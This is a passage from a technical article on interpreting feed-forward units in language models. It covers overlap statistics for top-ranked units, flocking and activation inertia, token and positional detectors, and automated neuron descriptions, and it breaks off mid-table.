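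Selection accounts for some of this success. Lim and Lauw chose the final 20 topics for their coherence in the same collection on which they then measured it, though they gave two of the three competing models the same advantage. The vote was also not very strict, since 15% to 24% of the dimensions passed it on the newsgroup posts. The result shows that many frequently active dimensions have coherent vocabularies, but not that the top dimension at a particular token reveals the topic there. For example, feed-forward unit 245 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small yielded separate groups of words about finance, appearance, places and sport, so its rank alone wouldn't reveal which of them a text was about.

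A large pool of words contains so many possible groups of ten that some will look meaningful by chance, which Lim and Lauw call a "false illusion of interpretability". They therefore ran the same search on 50,000 random sets of tokens. Each set yielded almost six topics on average, and the best topic in a set had an average coherence of 0.145, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for the tokens that GPT-2 small's units and dimensions promote. In the first LLaMA models, from 2023, the topics were less coherent, and several of the methods that had worked on GPT-2 did no better than random sets. More recent work still suggests that the set of active units carries information about subject matter. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* found that a layer's average activation differs little between subjects, and attributes the differences between subjects mainly to which units are active.

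### Matching the score to the question

| Question | Score to rank by |
|---|---|
| Which units are unusually active at this prefix? | distance from baseline |
| Which units add most to the stream here? | activation times output length, within each layer |
| Which units add most beyond what they usually add? | abs(a − μ) × L, within each layer |
| Do a few units dominate this layer? | share of the layer |
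| Which units does the model use most over a whole text? | absolute value, summed over tokens |
| Which units make "was" more likely as the next word? | estimated effect on "was" |

The third row combines two of the scores, giving 0.1 for A, 5.0 for B and 0.76 for C in the invented example. Distance from baseline is the best score to start with when following a sentence as it grows, because raw activation tends to put the same always-active units at the top of every prefix. Storing μ, σ and L with the activations makes it easy to re-sort the table by another score and see which units keep their rank.

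## Measuring how the top units change from one prefix to the next

The overlap between two top-k sets is the number of units they share divided by the number of units in either set, a ratio also known as the Jaccard similarity. If both sets have k units and share s of them, then

overlap = s / (2k − s)

If k is 10 in a layer of 3,072 units, as in GPT-2 small, and the top 10 units at "The river" and "The river bank" have 4 in common, the two sets contain 16 different units and the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. The overlap doesn't rise linearly with the number of shared units. It is 0.33 when five units, or half of the top 10, stay the same, and 0.82 when nine do.

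Two random sets of ten units from this layer share 10 × 10 / 3,072 ≈ 0.03 units on average, and about 97% of such pairs share none. This baseline is too low for judging the four shared units in the river sentence, because some units rank high on nearly every text. If 3 units are always in the top ten, any two prefixes have an overlap of at least 3/17 ≈ 0.18, whatever they are about. Only one of the river sentence's four shared units would then be left to explain.

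### Unrelated texts as the comparison

A fairer standard is the average overlap between the top-k sets of prefixes from unrelated texts, taken over pairs from a few hundred texts with the same layer, score and positions. If "The river" and "The river bank" overlap by 0.25 and unrelated texts overlap by 0.18 at those positions, the shared sentence might account for the remaining 0.07.

The random figure can be too low even if no unit is always on top. Let p be the share of prefixes, over many texts, at which a given unit is in the set. Two unrelated prefixes then share on average

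sum of p² over all units

Squaring gives extra weight to frequent units. Suppose a tenth of the 3,072 units are in the set at each prefix. If all units are equally frequent, two unrelated prefixes share about 31 units and overlap by 0.05. If instead 5% of the units are in every set and the rest fill the remaining places at random, the two prefixes share about 162 units and overlap by 0.36.

*SparSEEty* (2026) measured how often each unit is active on Wikipedia text and found skewed distributions in OPT-6.7B and other models that use a rectifier or a variant of it. In Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which are gated, the average frequency was near 0.5 because the method counted the larger half of each layer's activations as active.

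Ties can also inflate overlap. If 97% of a rectifier layer's 3,072 activations are zero, only about 92 units are nonzero, so a top-100 set must include about eight zeros. Some sorting code breaks ties by position in the list, which would add mostly the same units at every prefix. Dropping zeros from the sets avoids this.

It also matters which prefixes are compared. Suppose that at every token one unit leaves the top ten, always the one that has been there longest. Neighbouring prefixes then overlap by 0.82 throughout the text, yet prefixes ten tokens apart share nothing. Comparing each prefix with its neighbour measures the rate of turnover, while comparing each prefix with a fixed early one measures drift. (The fixed prefix shouldn't be the first token, whose top units mostly reflect its position.)

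Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured both overlaps in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model that starts from a masked text and fills it in over many passes. Overlap between neighbouring passes stayed steady, but overlap with the first pass fell quickly. Neighbouring passes were very similar in the earliest layers and became less so until about four-fifths of the way up, then slightly more similar again. These results show that steady turnover and large drift can occur together, but they don't carry over to a left-to-right model, because each pass covers the whole text rather than the next prefix.

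### How many units are active at one token

If each set contains a fraction f of the layer's units, the overlap expected by chance is about f / (2 − f).

For rectifier models, f can be the share of nonzero units. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, found that 96% to 97% of activations were zero in three sizes of OPT, compared with about 1% in Falcon 7B, which uses a smooth function. In an earlier and smaller rectifier model, Geva and colleagues had found 10% to 50% of a layer's units active. Some newer models still use rectifiers. *BitSparse* (2026) reports 92.7% zeros in Nemotron-H-8B, which squares the rectifier's output, and at least 91.7% in each of 256 batches of text. A 162-million-parameter model with the same function started training at about 50% zeros and quickly reached 82%.

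| Units in each set | Overlap of two random sets |
|---|---|
| 10 of 3,072 | 0.002 |
| 3%, the nonzero share in OPT-6.7B | 0.02 |
| 7%, the nonzero share in Nemotron-H-8B | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.33 |

For gated models, the answer depends largely on the rule for what counts as active. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) counts a unit as active if its output is above zero. On algebra word problems, Llama 3.1 70B had about 820,000 active units (36% of its roughly 2.3 million) at each generated token with ordinary prompts, and 790,000 (34%) when it wrote out its reasoning. This rule counts a barely positive unit the same as a very strong one.

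Szatkowski and colleagues instead asked how many units Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 can do without. At each token they kept the smallest set of units whose absolute activations add up to a chosen fraction of the layer's total, set the rest to zero, and lowered the fraction until accuracy had fallen by 1%. Larger models could generally do without a larger share of their units. The share also varied a lot between tasks, with no clear pattern. In LLaDA-8B it ranged from 51% on a test of pronoun reference to 83% on questions about everyday physical tasks. A cutoff tuned on one kind of text may therefore select sets of quite different sizes on another, which also changes the chance level.

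### Flocking

The best-known evidence that units stay active through a text comes from Dong and colleagues, who recorded activations at every token in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They scaled each token's activation vector to unit length and drew a map with a column for each unit and a row for each token. In both models, the map for the first 512 units of layer 10 over 512 tokens of a book had dark vertical streaks, which showed that units with relatively large activations at one token tended to have them at the others too. They call this flocking and report it in virtually all feed-forward layers.

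Dividing by length, like taking shares of the layer, leaves the ranking at each token unchanged, but it can change the ranking when activations are combined over tokens. Dong and colleagues score each unit for a whole text by taking the square root of the sum of its squared normalized activations. A unit that accounts for all the activity at one token and none elsewhere scores 1, however large its raw activation was, while a unit with a normalized activation of 0.1 at each of 500 tokens scores 2.2. Without the normalization, the enormous activations at the first token could determine the whole ranking.

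Dong and colleagues then compared the top units of different WikiText samples, which are passages from Wikipedia. In most layers, the overlap was low unless the sets were large. Always-active units would be on top in every sample, so the low overlap means they can't explain all of the streaks. The higher overlap for large sets isn't evidence of similarity, because random halves of a layer already overlap by 0.33. One weakness is that the paper shows persistence within a text on a map but reports the overlap between texts as a number. Measuring the overlap between distant tokens of the same text would have put both on one scale.

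The streaks don't depend on the text making sense. Dong and colleagues ran layer 18 of Gemma 7B on a passage of WikiText, on the same tokens in shuffled order, and on tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The streaks remained in the shuffled and random input, and were perhaps more consistent. Dong and colleagues suggest that something in real language makes activations more varied. This result comes from one layer of one model and is again judged from a picture, but it shows that flocking doesn't require a common subject. Comparing the top units of several random sequences would show whether the same units form the streaks each time.

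Similar persistence appears in the residual stream of newer models. *LoRA-Drop* (2026) reports that the vectors of nearby tokens are strongly predictable from one another in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-235B and two other models. Units that receive similar inputs at neighbouring tokens will have similar activations. However, the paper used cosine similarity, and any large component shared by all tokens raises that measure, even for tokens from unrelated texts.

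### Half the units, chosen from the prompt

Dong and colleagues used flocking to make models faster. Their method, GRIFFIN, runs the full model on the prompt, then generates the continuation using only the half of each layer's units that scored highest on the prompt. If the top units changed completely after the prompt, output quality should drop sharply.

They tested several ways of choosing the half on XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary of a news article after seeing one example. The score, Rouge-1, measures how many words the summary shares with a human-written one.

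| Units used for writing the summary | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| all | 27.15 | 26.86 |
| half, chosen from each article's own prompt | 24.75 | 25.86 |
| half, chosen once from all prompts in the dataset | 23.28 | 22.48 |
| half, chosen once from the example article | 21.11 | 19.76 |
| half, chosen by the size of their weights | 9.71 | 1.49 |

Choosing units by their activity matters a great deal, and choosing them separately for each article adds a smaller benefit. In Llama 2 7B, the fixed half chosen from the whole dataset scored 3.9 points below the full model, and the half chosen for each article scored 2.4 points below. In Gemma 7B the losses were 4.4 and 1.0 points, so choosing for each article helped more than in Llama. The dataset contains only news articles with the same instruction, so even the fixed half may suit that kind of text better than others.

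GRIFFIN also kept most of the full model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Llama 2 7B's score fell from 57.16% to 57.11% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and from 77.7% to 73.2% on a set of yes-or-no questions. These results are weaker evidence that the important units persist, because the full model processed all of the input except the last token. On running text, GRIFFIN stayed closer to the full model when the prompt was long and the continuation was short. This is consistent with the set of important units changing slowly as the text goes on.

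### Activation inertia

In *First Activations Matter*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that the preceding tokens influence which units are active more than the current token's meaning does, which they call activation inertia. To show this, they ran each of the first 16 tokens of an XSum prompt through the model alone, then ran all 16 as one sequence. They did the same with four random tokens. More of the tokens had the same active units when run as a sequence, especially in the random case.

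The comparison shows that context changes which units are active, but not how large that effect is relative to the effect of the current token. Comparing the two requires measuring how much the set of active units changes when only the earlier text differs and how much it changes when only the current token differs. Running a token alone also changes its position as well as its context. Unless the tokenizer adds a begin-of-sequence token, the token comes first in the input, where activations are atypical.

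The evidence is also thin. In larger plots of the same kind, Ma and colleagues found more noticeable stripes for tokens in a sequence, but wrote that the pattern for sentences was not "very pronounced" in either case. They acknowledge that they used limited data and left out ablation studies. They also argue on theoretical grounds that, because a few tokens in a text receive most of the attention, those tokens largely determine which units are active. But the current token also reaches every feed-forward layer directly through the residual stream, and they don't compare the size of that contribution with attention's.

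Their other test compares the activation patterns of 13 short texts. The baseline is "### Article: Almost one million people visited the city". In some versions Ma and colleagues removed the opening "### Article:", and in others they kept it and changed a word, for example "Almost" to "Nearly" or "Less than", or "city" to "restaurant". The versions that kept the opening were more similar to the baseline than to the versions without it. Ma and colleagues take this as support for their claim.

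This is fair evidence that the opening matters, but it is a poor test of meaning. "Nearly" and "Almost" mean practically the same thing, so swapping them should change little even if the current token's meaning were decisive. Removing the opening also changes the text's first token, so the test changes two things at once. Ma and colleagues included "Almost one million aliens visited the planet" as an example of a dissimilar text, yet three of the other texts, including "Almost one million people visited the restaurant", were more similar to it than to any other text. "Almost one million people visited the city", which is also in the table, differs from the restaurant text by a single word and also lacks the opening, so under any explanation it should have been the closer match.

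Ma and colleagues still agree with Dong and colleagues on the weaker finding that tokens in a sequence share more active units than the same tokens run separately. They also agree that random words strengthen this effect. Whether the earlier text has more influence than the current token is still an open question.

### Counting the units a text has used

Instead of comparing prefixes in pairs, Mirzadeh and colleagues counted how many units had been active at least once since the start of a text. In OPT-6.7B, about half of all units were still unused after 150 tokens of WikiText. They compared this kind of count with what would happen if the active units were drawn at random at every token. A unit that is inactive at a share z of tokens would then still be unused after t tokens with probability

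z^t

With z at 0.97, only about 1% of the units would be unused after 150 tokens. The large gap shows that the model uses many of the same units over and over.

The random comparison can't show that the text determines which units are active, because it gives every unit in a layer the same chance of being active, whereas units differ widely in how often they are active on any text. Suppose half the units are never active and the other half are each active at a random 6% of tokens. The average is still 3%, and almost exactly half the units are unused after 150 tokens, even though the text had no influence on which ones. Counting the units used over 150 tokens from 150 different texts would distinguish the text's influence from these overall differences between units. If a single text favours certain units, fewer units should be used over 150 of its tokens than over the mixture.

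Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the model could continue a text using only the units it had already used. After 128 tokens, they alternated stretches of normal processing with stretches in which the model could use only the units already loaded. Prediction error rose slightly, and it rose much more when they chose the available units at random. Frequently active units alone would again produce this difference, since any long text would already have used them.

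*CoreInfer* (Wang, Vahidian and colleagues, 2024) first finds the "core neurons" of each token, which in the main experiments are the top 40% of the units with positive activations. It then counts how many tokens each unit is a core neuron for, and the units with the highest counts become the core neurons of the whole text. The method kept 20% of the units for question answering and 40% for translation.

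In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the core neurons of a text changed a good deal during the first 100 tokens and hardly at all between tokens 200 and 300. Adding 8 tokens to a 256-token text changed 3% of its core neurons, and adding 64 changed 6%. The researchers connect this stability to the text's meaning, which the added tokens did not alter.

But much of the stability comes from the counting. Eight more tokens supply only 8 of 264 votes, so the result can't change much even if the new tokens have quite different top units. A running tally settles down on almost any input, just as the average of many dice rolls does. Comparing the core neurons of the first 256 tokens with those of the next 64 taken separately would show whether the units themselves had become stable. Another of their plots avoids this problem because it shows the core neurons of single tokens. Across 50 sentences,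 tokens from the same sentence had more similar core neurons in layer 25 than tokens from different sentences.

### The connection to meaning

Wang and colleagues give better evidence for a link with meaning when they compare separate texts. They ran news items on business, sport, world affairs and science through the model, and the core neurons clustered by topic in every layer, most clearly in the deeper ones. They also used two collections of sentence pairs rated for similarity of meaning. The overlap between the two sentences' core neurons correlated with these ratings at 0.65 and 0.51 in Llama 3.1 8B, and at 0.56 and 0.42 in OPT-6.7B.

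These are moderate correlations, and some of the effect may come from vocabulary. Sentences with similar meanings tend to use the same words, and units that respond to particular words would then be active in both. Pairs that say the same thing in different words, or different things in nearly the same words, would separate the two. Even so, the link is strong enough for others to build on. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) picks training texts by how similar their most influential neurons are to those of a few target examples. (It ranks them by estimated effect on a layer's output and includes neurons in the attention layers.)

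This finding is compatible with flocking on random tokens because the studies measure different things. Dong and colleagues measured how steady the active units are within one text, while Wang and colleagues measured which pairs of texts share more active units. Two football reports can share more units than a football report and a recipe, even if a string of random tokens has steadier units than any of them. Flocking on random tokens does count against Wang and colleagues' explanation that core neurons are stable because meaning is stable, since a random string has no stable meaning.

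In Llama 3 8B, a newer model, *GLASS* (2025) found that a ranking based on the prompt identified the units critical for the input only slightly better than a general ranking that ignored the prompt. Averaged over the 32 layers, the overlap with a reference set of critical units was 0.527 for the prompt-based ranking, 0.510 for the general ranking and 0.604 for a combination of the two. If the sets are of equal size, they shared 69%, 68% and 75% of their units, respectively. Random choice would give 50% if each set contained half of the layer's units, as in the paper's tests of generated text.

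So a general ranking does nearly as well as one made for the text at hand, though each includes units that the other leaves out. Wang and colleagues' emphasis on meaning and the random-input results are both consistent with a large group of units being active on most texts and a smaller group varying with the input. This doesn't establish how large each group is among the top ten units at a prefix, because half a layer of Llama 3 8B is 7,168 units.

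## Testing whether a unit responds to a word

Suppose a unit's activation ranks far down its layer at "The river" and enters the top ten at "The river bank". The unit may respond to the word "bank", but it may equally respond to any noun, to whatever follows "river", or to the third position in a text. One sentence can't separate these explanations, because they all predict a high activation at the same token. More sentences containing "bank" help only a little, since a unit that responds to every noun would also be active on "bank" in those sentences.

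Testing the claim takes two measures over a large body of text:

- how often the unit is active when the word occurs, or P(active | word)
- how often the word is present when the unit is active, or P(word | active)

A token detector must have both a high P(active | word) and a high P(word | active). A unit that is always active has a high P(active | word) for every word, but a tiny P(word | active) for nearly all of them. A unit that is active only on the "bank" of "savings bank" has a P(word | active) of 1 for "bank", but a low P(active | word) because it is inactive on most occurrences of the word.

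(The usual names for these measures, precision and recall, are easy to mix up. If the unit counts as a detector of the word, P(word | active) is its precision. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat the word as a prediction of the unit's activity instead, so for them the same quantity is recall.)

### Rare words and false alarms

Take a word that makes up 1 token in 10,000, and a unit that is active on 80% of its occurrences and on 0.1% of all other tokens. A million tokens of text would then give roughly these counts:

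| | Word | Other tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Unit inactive | 20 | 998,900 | 998,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The unit is 800 times as likely to be active on the word as on another token. Yet the word is present at only 80 of its 1,080 active tokens, or about 7%. In general,

P(word | active) = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

where p is the word's frequency, h is the share of its occurrences on which the unit is active, and f is the share of other tokens on which it is active. To bring the 7% up to 50%, f would have to fall from 1 token in 1,000 to 1 in 12,500. To reach 95%, it would have to fall to about 1 in 240,000. For a word that makes up 5% of all tokens, on the other hand, the original 80% and 0.1% already give 98%. The same two rates can describe a good detector of a common word and a poor detector of a rare one.

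A balanced test set hides the problem. If a researcher compares 1,000 occurrences of the rare word with 1,000 other tokens, the unit will be active on about 800 of the first group and 1 of the second, giving a P(word | active) of 99.9% on the test set. The probability is much lower in ordinary text, where other tokens outnumber the word by 9,999 to 1.

Testing a rare word also takes a lot of text. A million tokens contain only 100 occurrences of this one, so the 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Sorting the 1,000 false alarms by token helps to check the label. If most of them are "banks" and "Bank", the label was too narrow, and the unit may detect the whole family of forms. If they are spread over hundreds of unrelated tokens, "bank" is a poor name for the unit.

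In a gated model, both measures depend on the threshold for calling a unit active. Raising the threshold can lower P(active | word) but never raise it, and it often raises P(word | active), so neither figure is very informative unless the threshold is reported with it.

### Combining the two measures

Reporting only one of the measures favours labels that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on the three pets.

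| Label | Active when the label applies | Label applies when active | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

"Dog" scores as high as "pet" on the first measure, and "animal" scores as high as "pet" on the second. "Pet" scores higher than both only on the overlap, which is the same ratio used for top-k sets.

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for the scores that researchers use to evaluate labels. In the first, they took a label known to suit a unit and randomly deleted half of its positive cases, which makes it too narrow. In the second, they added random positive cases until the label covered twice as many inputs, which makes it too broad. A usable score should fall both times. Of the 18 scores they tested, five passed: overlap, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), correlation, cosine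 similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Accuracy failed for the rare word because it barely distinguished between two very different labels. Over the million tokens, the label "active on this word" is wrong at 1,020 and the label "never active" is wrong at 1,080, so their accuracies are 99.90% and 99.89%. The overlap between the word's occurrences and the unit's active tokens is a much fairer measure, at 80/1,100, or 0.07. It still helps to report the two measures beside it, because a low overlap doesn't show whether a label is too broad or too narrow.

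### Dead units and token detectors in OPT

Voita and colleagues applied strict versions of both measures to OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, online discussions and code, and recorded only whether each unit was active, which in a rectifier model means nonzero. Loading one layer at a time let them do this on a single GPU.

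Many units were never active, even across a larger collection of over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units were "dead" in this sense. Dead units were common only in the first half of the network. The larger models had more dead units, and their other units were active less often.

A unit is "dead" here if it was never active in the sample of text. If tokens were independent, a unit with no activations in 20 million tokens could still be active on about 1 in 7 million, so a detector for a rare surname could look dead. Voita and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that it would fit their view that some units in early layers are dedicated to specific patterns. Dead units also leave fewer candidates for a ranking. A layer of the largest model has 36,864 units, and if 70% of them are dead, every top-k set comes from the other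 11,000 or so.

They identified token detectors in three steps:

1. Keep the units for which no more than five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each of these units, list the tokens on which it is active at least 95% of the time.
3. Count the unit as a token detector if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

Step 2 sets a minimum for P(active | word), and step 3 sets one for P(word | active), using a small group of tokens instead of one word. The invented unit above would fail both, with 80% and 7%. Meeting the 95% minimum in step 2 is weaker evidence for rare tokens, because a unit that is active on all five occurrences of a token could have a true rate as low as 55%.

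The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, more than any smaller model, but under 0.3% of its roughly 2.4 million units. Most detect several forms of one word. For example, a unit in layer 5 detects "weather", capitalized or not, with or without a space before it, and one in layer 10 detects "he", "him" and "himself" in various spellings. A researcher who tested only " weather", with the space, would underestimate P(word | active), because the other three forms would count as false alarms.

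In the smaller models, the number of detectors rises over the first layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion or more parameters already have many detectors in the first layer. Each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. In the largest model, no layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, around a fifth of the vocabulary. So a model with no "bank" detector in one layer may still have one in another.

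Voita and colleagues repeated the counts for bigrams and trigrams (pairs and triples of consecutive tokens). Again, larger models had more specialized units, and each layer covered mostly new combinations. The gap between large and small models was wider than for single tokens. A unit that detects the pair "river bank" would pass a test for "bank" based on P(word | active) but fail one based on P(active | word), because most occurrences of "bank" don't follow "river".

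The 350-million-parameter OPT model was an exception. It had no dead units, and its units were not selective for a few tokens. It rescales the stream after each attention and feed-forward step, whereas the other sizes do so before. A small design change can apparently determine whether token detectors form at all, so the OPT counts may not carry over to newer models. The rule "nonzero means active" also fails for gated models such as Llama and Qwen. However, there is some evidence for the depth pattern in a newer model. The groups of units that Shilov and colleagues found for the endings *-s* and *-ly* in Llama-3.1-8B all lie in its first seven layers.

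### Detectors that suppress their own trigger

Voita and colleagues compared each token detector's output vector with the output vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary to see which tokens the unit promotes and which it suppresses. The "weather" unit promotes "patterns" and "conditions", both plausible next words. The tokens it suppresses most include " weather" and " Weather", which also activate it. A "school" unit similarly promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" and suppresses "school" in its various forms. For over 80% of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the tokens that trigger them.

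Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the identity of the current token from the residual stream while it builds up a prediction of the next one. Earlier researchers had looked only at the promoted tokens, and thought that later additions to the stream gradually bury the current token. The evidence for active removal comes from the weights, which show the direction in which the units push but not how much of the token's identity they remove, since adding a vector with a small norm barely changes a residual stream with a large one.

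The finding also affects how units are labeled. Someone who looked only at the unit's activations would call it a "weather" unit and might assume that it makes the model more likely to write about weather, but its direct effect is to make the word "weather" less likely to come next. If they looked only at the tokens it promotes, they might call it a "patterns and conditions" unit instead.

### Units that respond to position

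While studying dead units, Voita and colleagues noticed some that were active only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. They then measured how much each unit's activity depends on position:

I = (1/T) × Σ [ f(t) log(f(t)/f) + (1 − f(t)) log((1 − f(t))/(1 − f)) ]

Here f(t) is the share of texts in which the unit is active at position t, f is its average over all T positions, and the sum runs over those positions. The quantity is the mutual information between activity and position. It is zero for a unit that is active in 10% of texts at every position, and 0.33 (with natural logarithms) for a unit that is always active at one tenth of the positions and never elsewhere. They used texts of 2,048 tokens and counted a unit as positional if its value was above 0.05.

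OPT models below 6.7 billion parameters have many units that switch on and off repeatedly along the text. For example, ten such units in the second layer of OPT-125M together cover all positions. Larger models have no units of this kind. Their positional units follow looser patterns, such as never being active beyond a certain point.

To see where such units come from, Voita and colleagues trained two models of the smallest size, one with the usual position vectors and one without. Both developed strongly positional units, but only the model with position vectors developed units that switch on and off repeatedly, and these appeared only late in training. Gurnee and colleagues used the same method to find positional units in GPT-2, mostly in layers 0 to 2, so positional units aren't limited to rectifier models.

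In a short sentence, a unit that responds to position can seem to respond to a word. A unit active only at the third position will peak at "bank" in "The river bank" and at "dogs" in "I love dogs". The 0.05 cutoff can miss such units. For example, a unit active at exactly the first ten of 2,048 positions has a mutual information of only about 0.03. Testing the word at many positions in many natural texts is therefore safer than relying on a published list of positional units.

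### Single-token and previous-token units in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues first looked for units that recur when the same model is retrained from a different random start, and only then examined what these units respond to. They suspected that recurring units would be easier to interpret.

Gurnee and colleagues had five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. For each unit in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the others over 100 million tokens, and averaged these best correlations. The best match among so many candidates will always correlate fairly well, so they also computed the best correlation with random mixtures of a layer's units and subtracted it. They counted a unit as universal if the difference was more than 0.5. By this measure, 1,253 of 98,304 units (1.3%) were universal in GPT-2 medium, 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which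 gives the overall range of 1% to 5%. They say there is no principled reason to choose 0.5 as the cutoff. They also suggest that universal units may become rarer in larger models, but Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT-2 small and its percentage of universal units is less than a third as high.

To find out what the universal units respond to, they wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test is a yes-or-no label for every token, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun". The score is the share of the variance in a unit's activation that the label removes:

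1 − [(1 − β) × variance where the label is no + β × variance where it is yes] / total variance

where β is the share of tokens with the label "yes". Unlike the counts used for OPT, this needs no threshold for being active, which suits GPT-2, whose smooth nonlinearity rarely gives exact zeros.

The score also depends on how strong the activations are. If the invented unit for the rare word has an activation of 1 whenever it is active, the label "is this word" removes only 6% of the variance. If its activation is instead 10 on the word and 1 on the false alarms, the label removes 71%, while the two counting measures stay at 80% and 7%. Both kinds of measure are needed to show that the word accounts for most of the unit's strong activity but only a small share of the times it is active.

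The most common universal units respond to a single word or part of a word, and most are in the first two layers. A common word such as "on" can have four different tokens, with or without a capital and with or without a space in front. Duplicate units for the same word sometimes respond differently to these variants. Each unit in one subfamily responds most to a single letter of the alphabet and less strongly to tokens that begin with it, and 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such universal unit. Gurnee and colleagues interpret all of these units as an extension of the model's initial token vectors, which may lack room for all the necessary information about a token.

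Gurnee and colleagues found the previous-token units by accident, after noticing one unit that seemed to depend entirely on whether the previous token contained a comma. They then shifted all their single-token labels by one place, so that each position carried the label of the token before it, and reran the tests. They found many more such units, most often in layers 4 to 6. Since a feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, these units must rely on attention to bring in information about the earlier token.

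A unit's activation can peak one token after the word it responds to. In "The river bank", a unit that responds when the previous token is "river" has a high activation at "bank", where it looks like a unit for "bank". A simple check is to mark every token that comes straight after "river" and see whether this label explains more of the variance in the unit's activation than the label "is the word *bank*". The check only works if the texts contain enough cases of "bank" without "river" before it and of "river" followed by other words.

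Shifting the label the other way, to the token before the word, tests whether a unit's activation predicts the word. In the last layers of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues found units that make years such as "1970" less likely as the next token, but are active far more often when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that such units become active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being overconfident. A test that used only the current token would not detect this connection with years.

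### Building a description from examples

The tests described so far need a candidate word. Without one, the usual approach is to collect the prefixes at which the unit is most active and look for what they have in common. A person can do this for a few units, although the top examples alone can be misleading. Researchers have automated the process for whole models.

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, turn the examples into a tree of trigger and context tokens. They applied the method to every unit in a six-layer model, starting from the 20 texts of 1,024 tokens with the highest activation for each unit. For one text, it works as follows:

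1. Find the token with the highest activation and treat it as the trigger.
2. Delete everything else, then restore the preceding tokens one at a time until the trigger's activation is at least half of what it was in the full text.
3. Replace each remaining context token with a padding token and measure how far the activation drops. A large drop marks the token as important.
4. Have DistilBERT, a small bidirectional model, suggest substitutes for the important tokens, and keep the variants on which the activation stays above half.
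5. Add the results to the tree, with the trigger at the root of its branch and the important context behind it. Tokens that merely take up space become wildcards.

The tree can then predict the unit's activation on new text. At each token, it checks for a matching trigger and works backwards through the context. A tree for one unit in layer 4 captured a combination that a test for a single word would have missed. It required the tokens of "category: reptiles" and, a variable distance further back, "idae", the ending of scientific names such as "Gekkonidae".

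Foote and colleagues built each tree from half of the unit's 20 texts and tested it on the other half. They counted a unit as active when its activation exceeded half its maximum. One comparison method ignores context and predicts activity on any token that activated the unit before. The other requires an exact match of the token and the five before it. In this table, precision is the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall is the share of real activations that were predicted.

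| Method | Layer 0: precision, recall, F1 | Layer 5: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 0.67, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.68, 0.37 |
| Token alone | 0.45, 0.89, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.81, 0.27 |
| Token and exact context | 0.97, 0.13, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.26, 0.28 |

In the first layer, the token alone predicts 89% of the unit's high activations, but more than half of its predictions are false alarms, so context matters even there. By the last layer, four out of five predictions from the token alone are wrong, and the tree does only moderately better. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later units responding to more abstract ideas, which many different words can express. Ten texts can't contain all of those words, so a tree that matches exact tokens misses the rest.

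These figures are probably generous. The test texts were also among the 20 that activate the unit most, so high activations are much more common there than in ordinary text, and false alarms affect the figures less. The model was a favourable case too, because its nonlinearity encourages each unit to respond to one thing.

### Descriptions written by language models

A plain-language description can cover an idea that no list of tokens fully captures. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* introduced a way to produce and score such descriptions. Many later methods build on it, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). GPT-4 read the texts that most activated a unit in GPT-2 XL and wrote a description. A language model then used the description to predict the unit's activation at every token of other texts,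 a step called simulation. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that the method worked worse on larger models.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the procedure and applied it to all 458,752 units of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They are at Transluce, a research organization that publishes tools for understanding AI systems. Their method has four main steps:

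1. Run the model over a million chat conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. For each unit, keep the excerpts with the highest activations and, separately, those with the most negative ones, because the units are gated.
2. Show 10 to 20 of these excerpts to a language model, with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
3. For each candidate, have a simulator predict the activation at every token, on a scale from 0 to 10, in the unit's 20 most activating held-out excerpts and 5 random ones.
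4. Keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

Comparing candidate explanations matters a great deal. For unit 8883 in the last layer, one candidate described mentions of stability and reliability and scored 0.08. Another listed the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" and scored 0.86. The unit evidently responds to spelling, though either explanation could seem right to someone who had just seen it peak at "stable". The project cost about $21,000, or under five cents per unit.

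Choi and colleagues compared the results with descriptions that one of them wrote by hand for 100 random units. The annotator spent 3.6 minutes on each unit and could revise a description after seeing its score. The table shows these results and those of a newer method.

| Descriptions | Model | Units scored | Average score |
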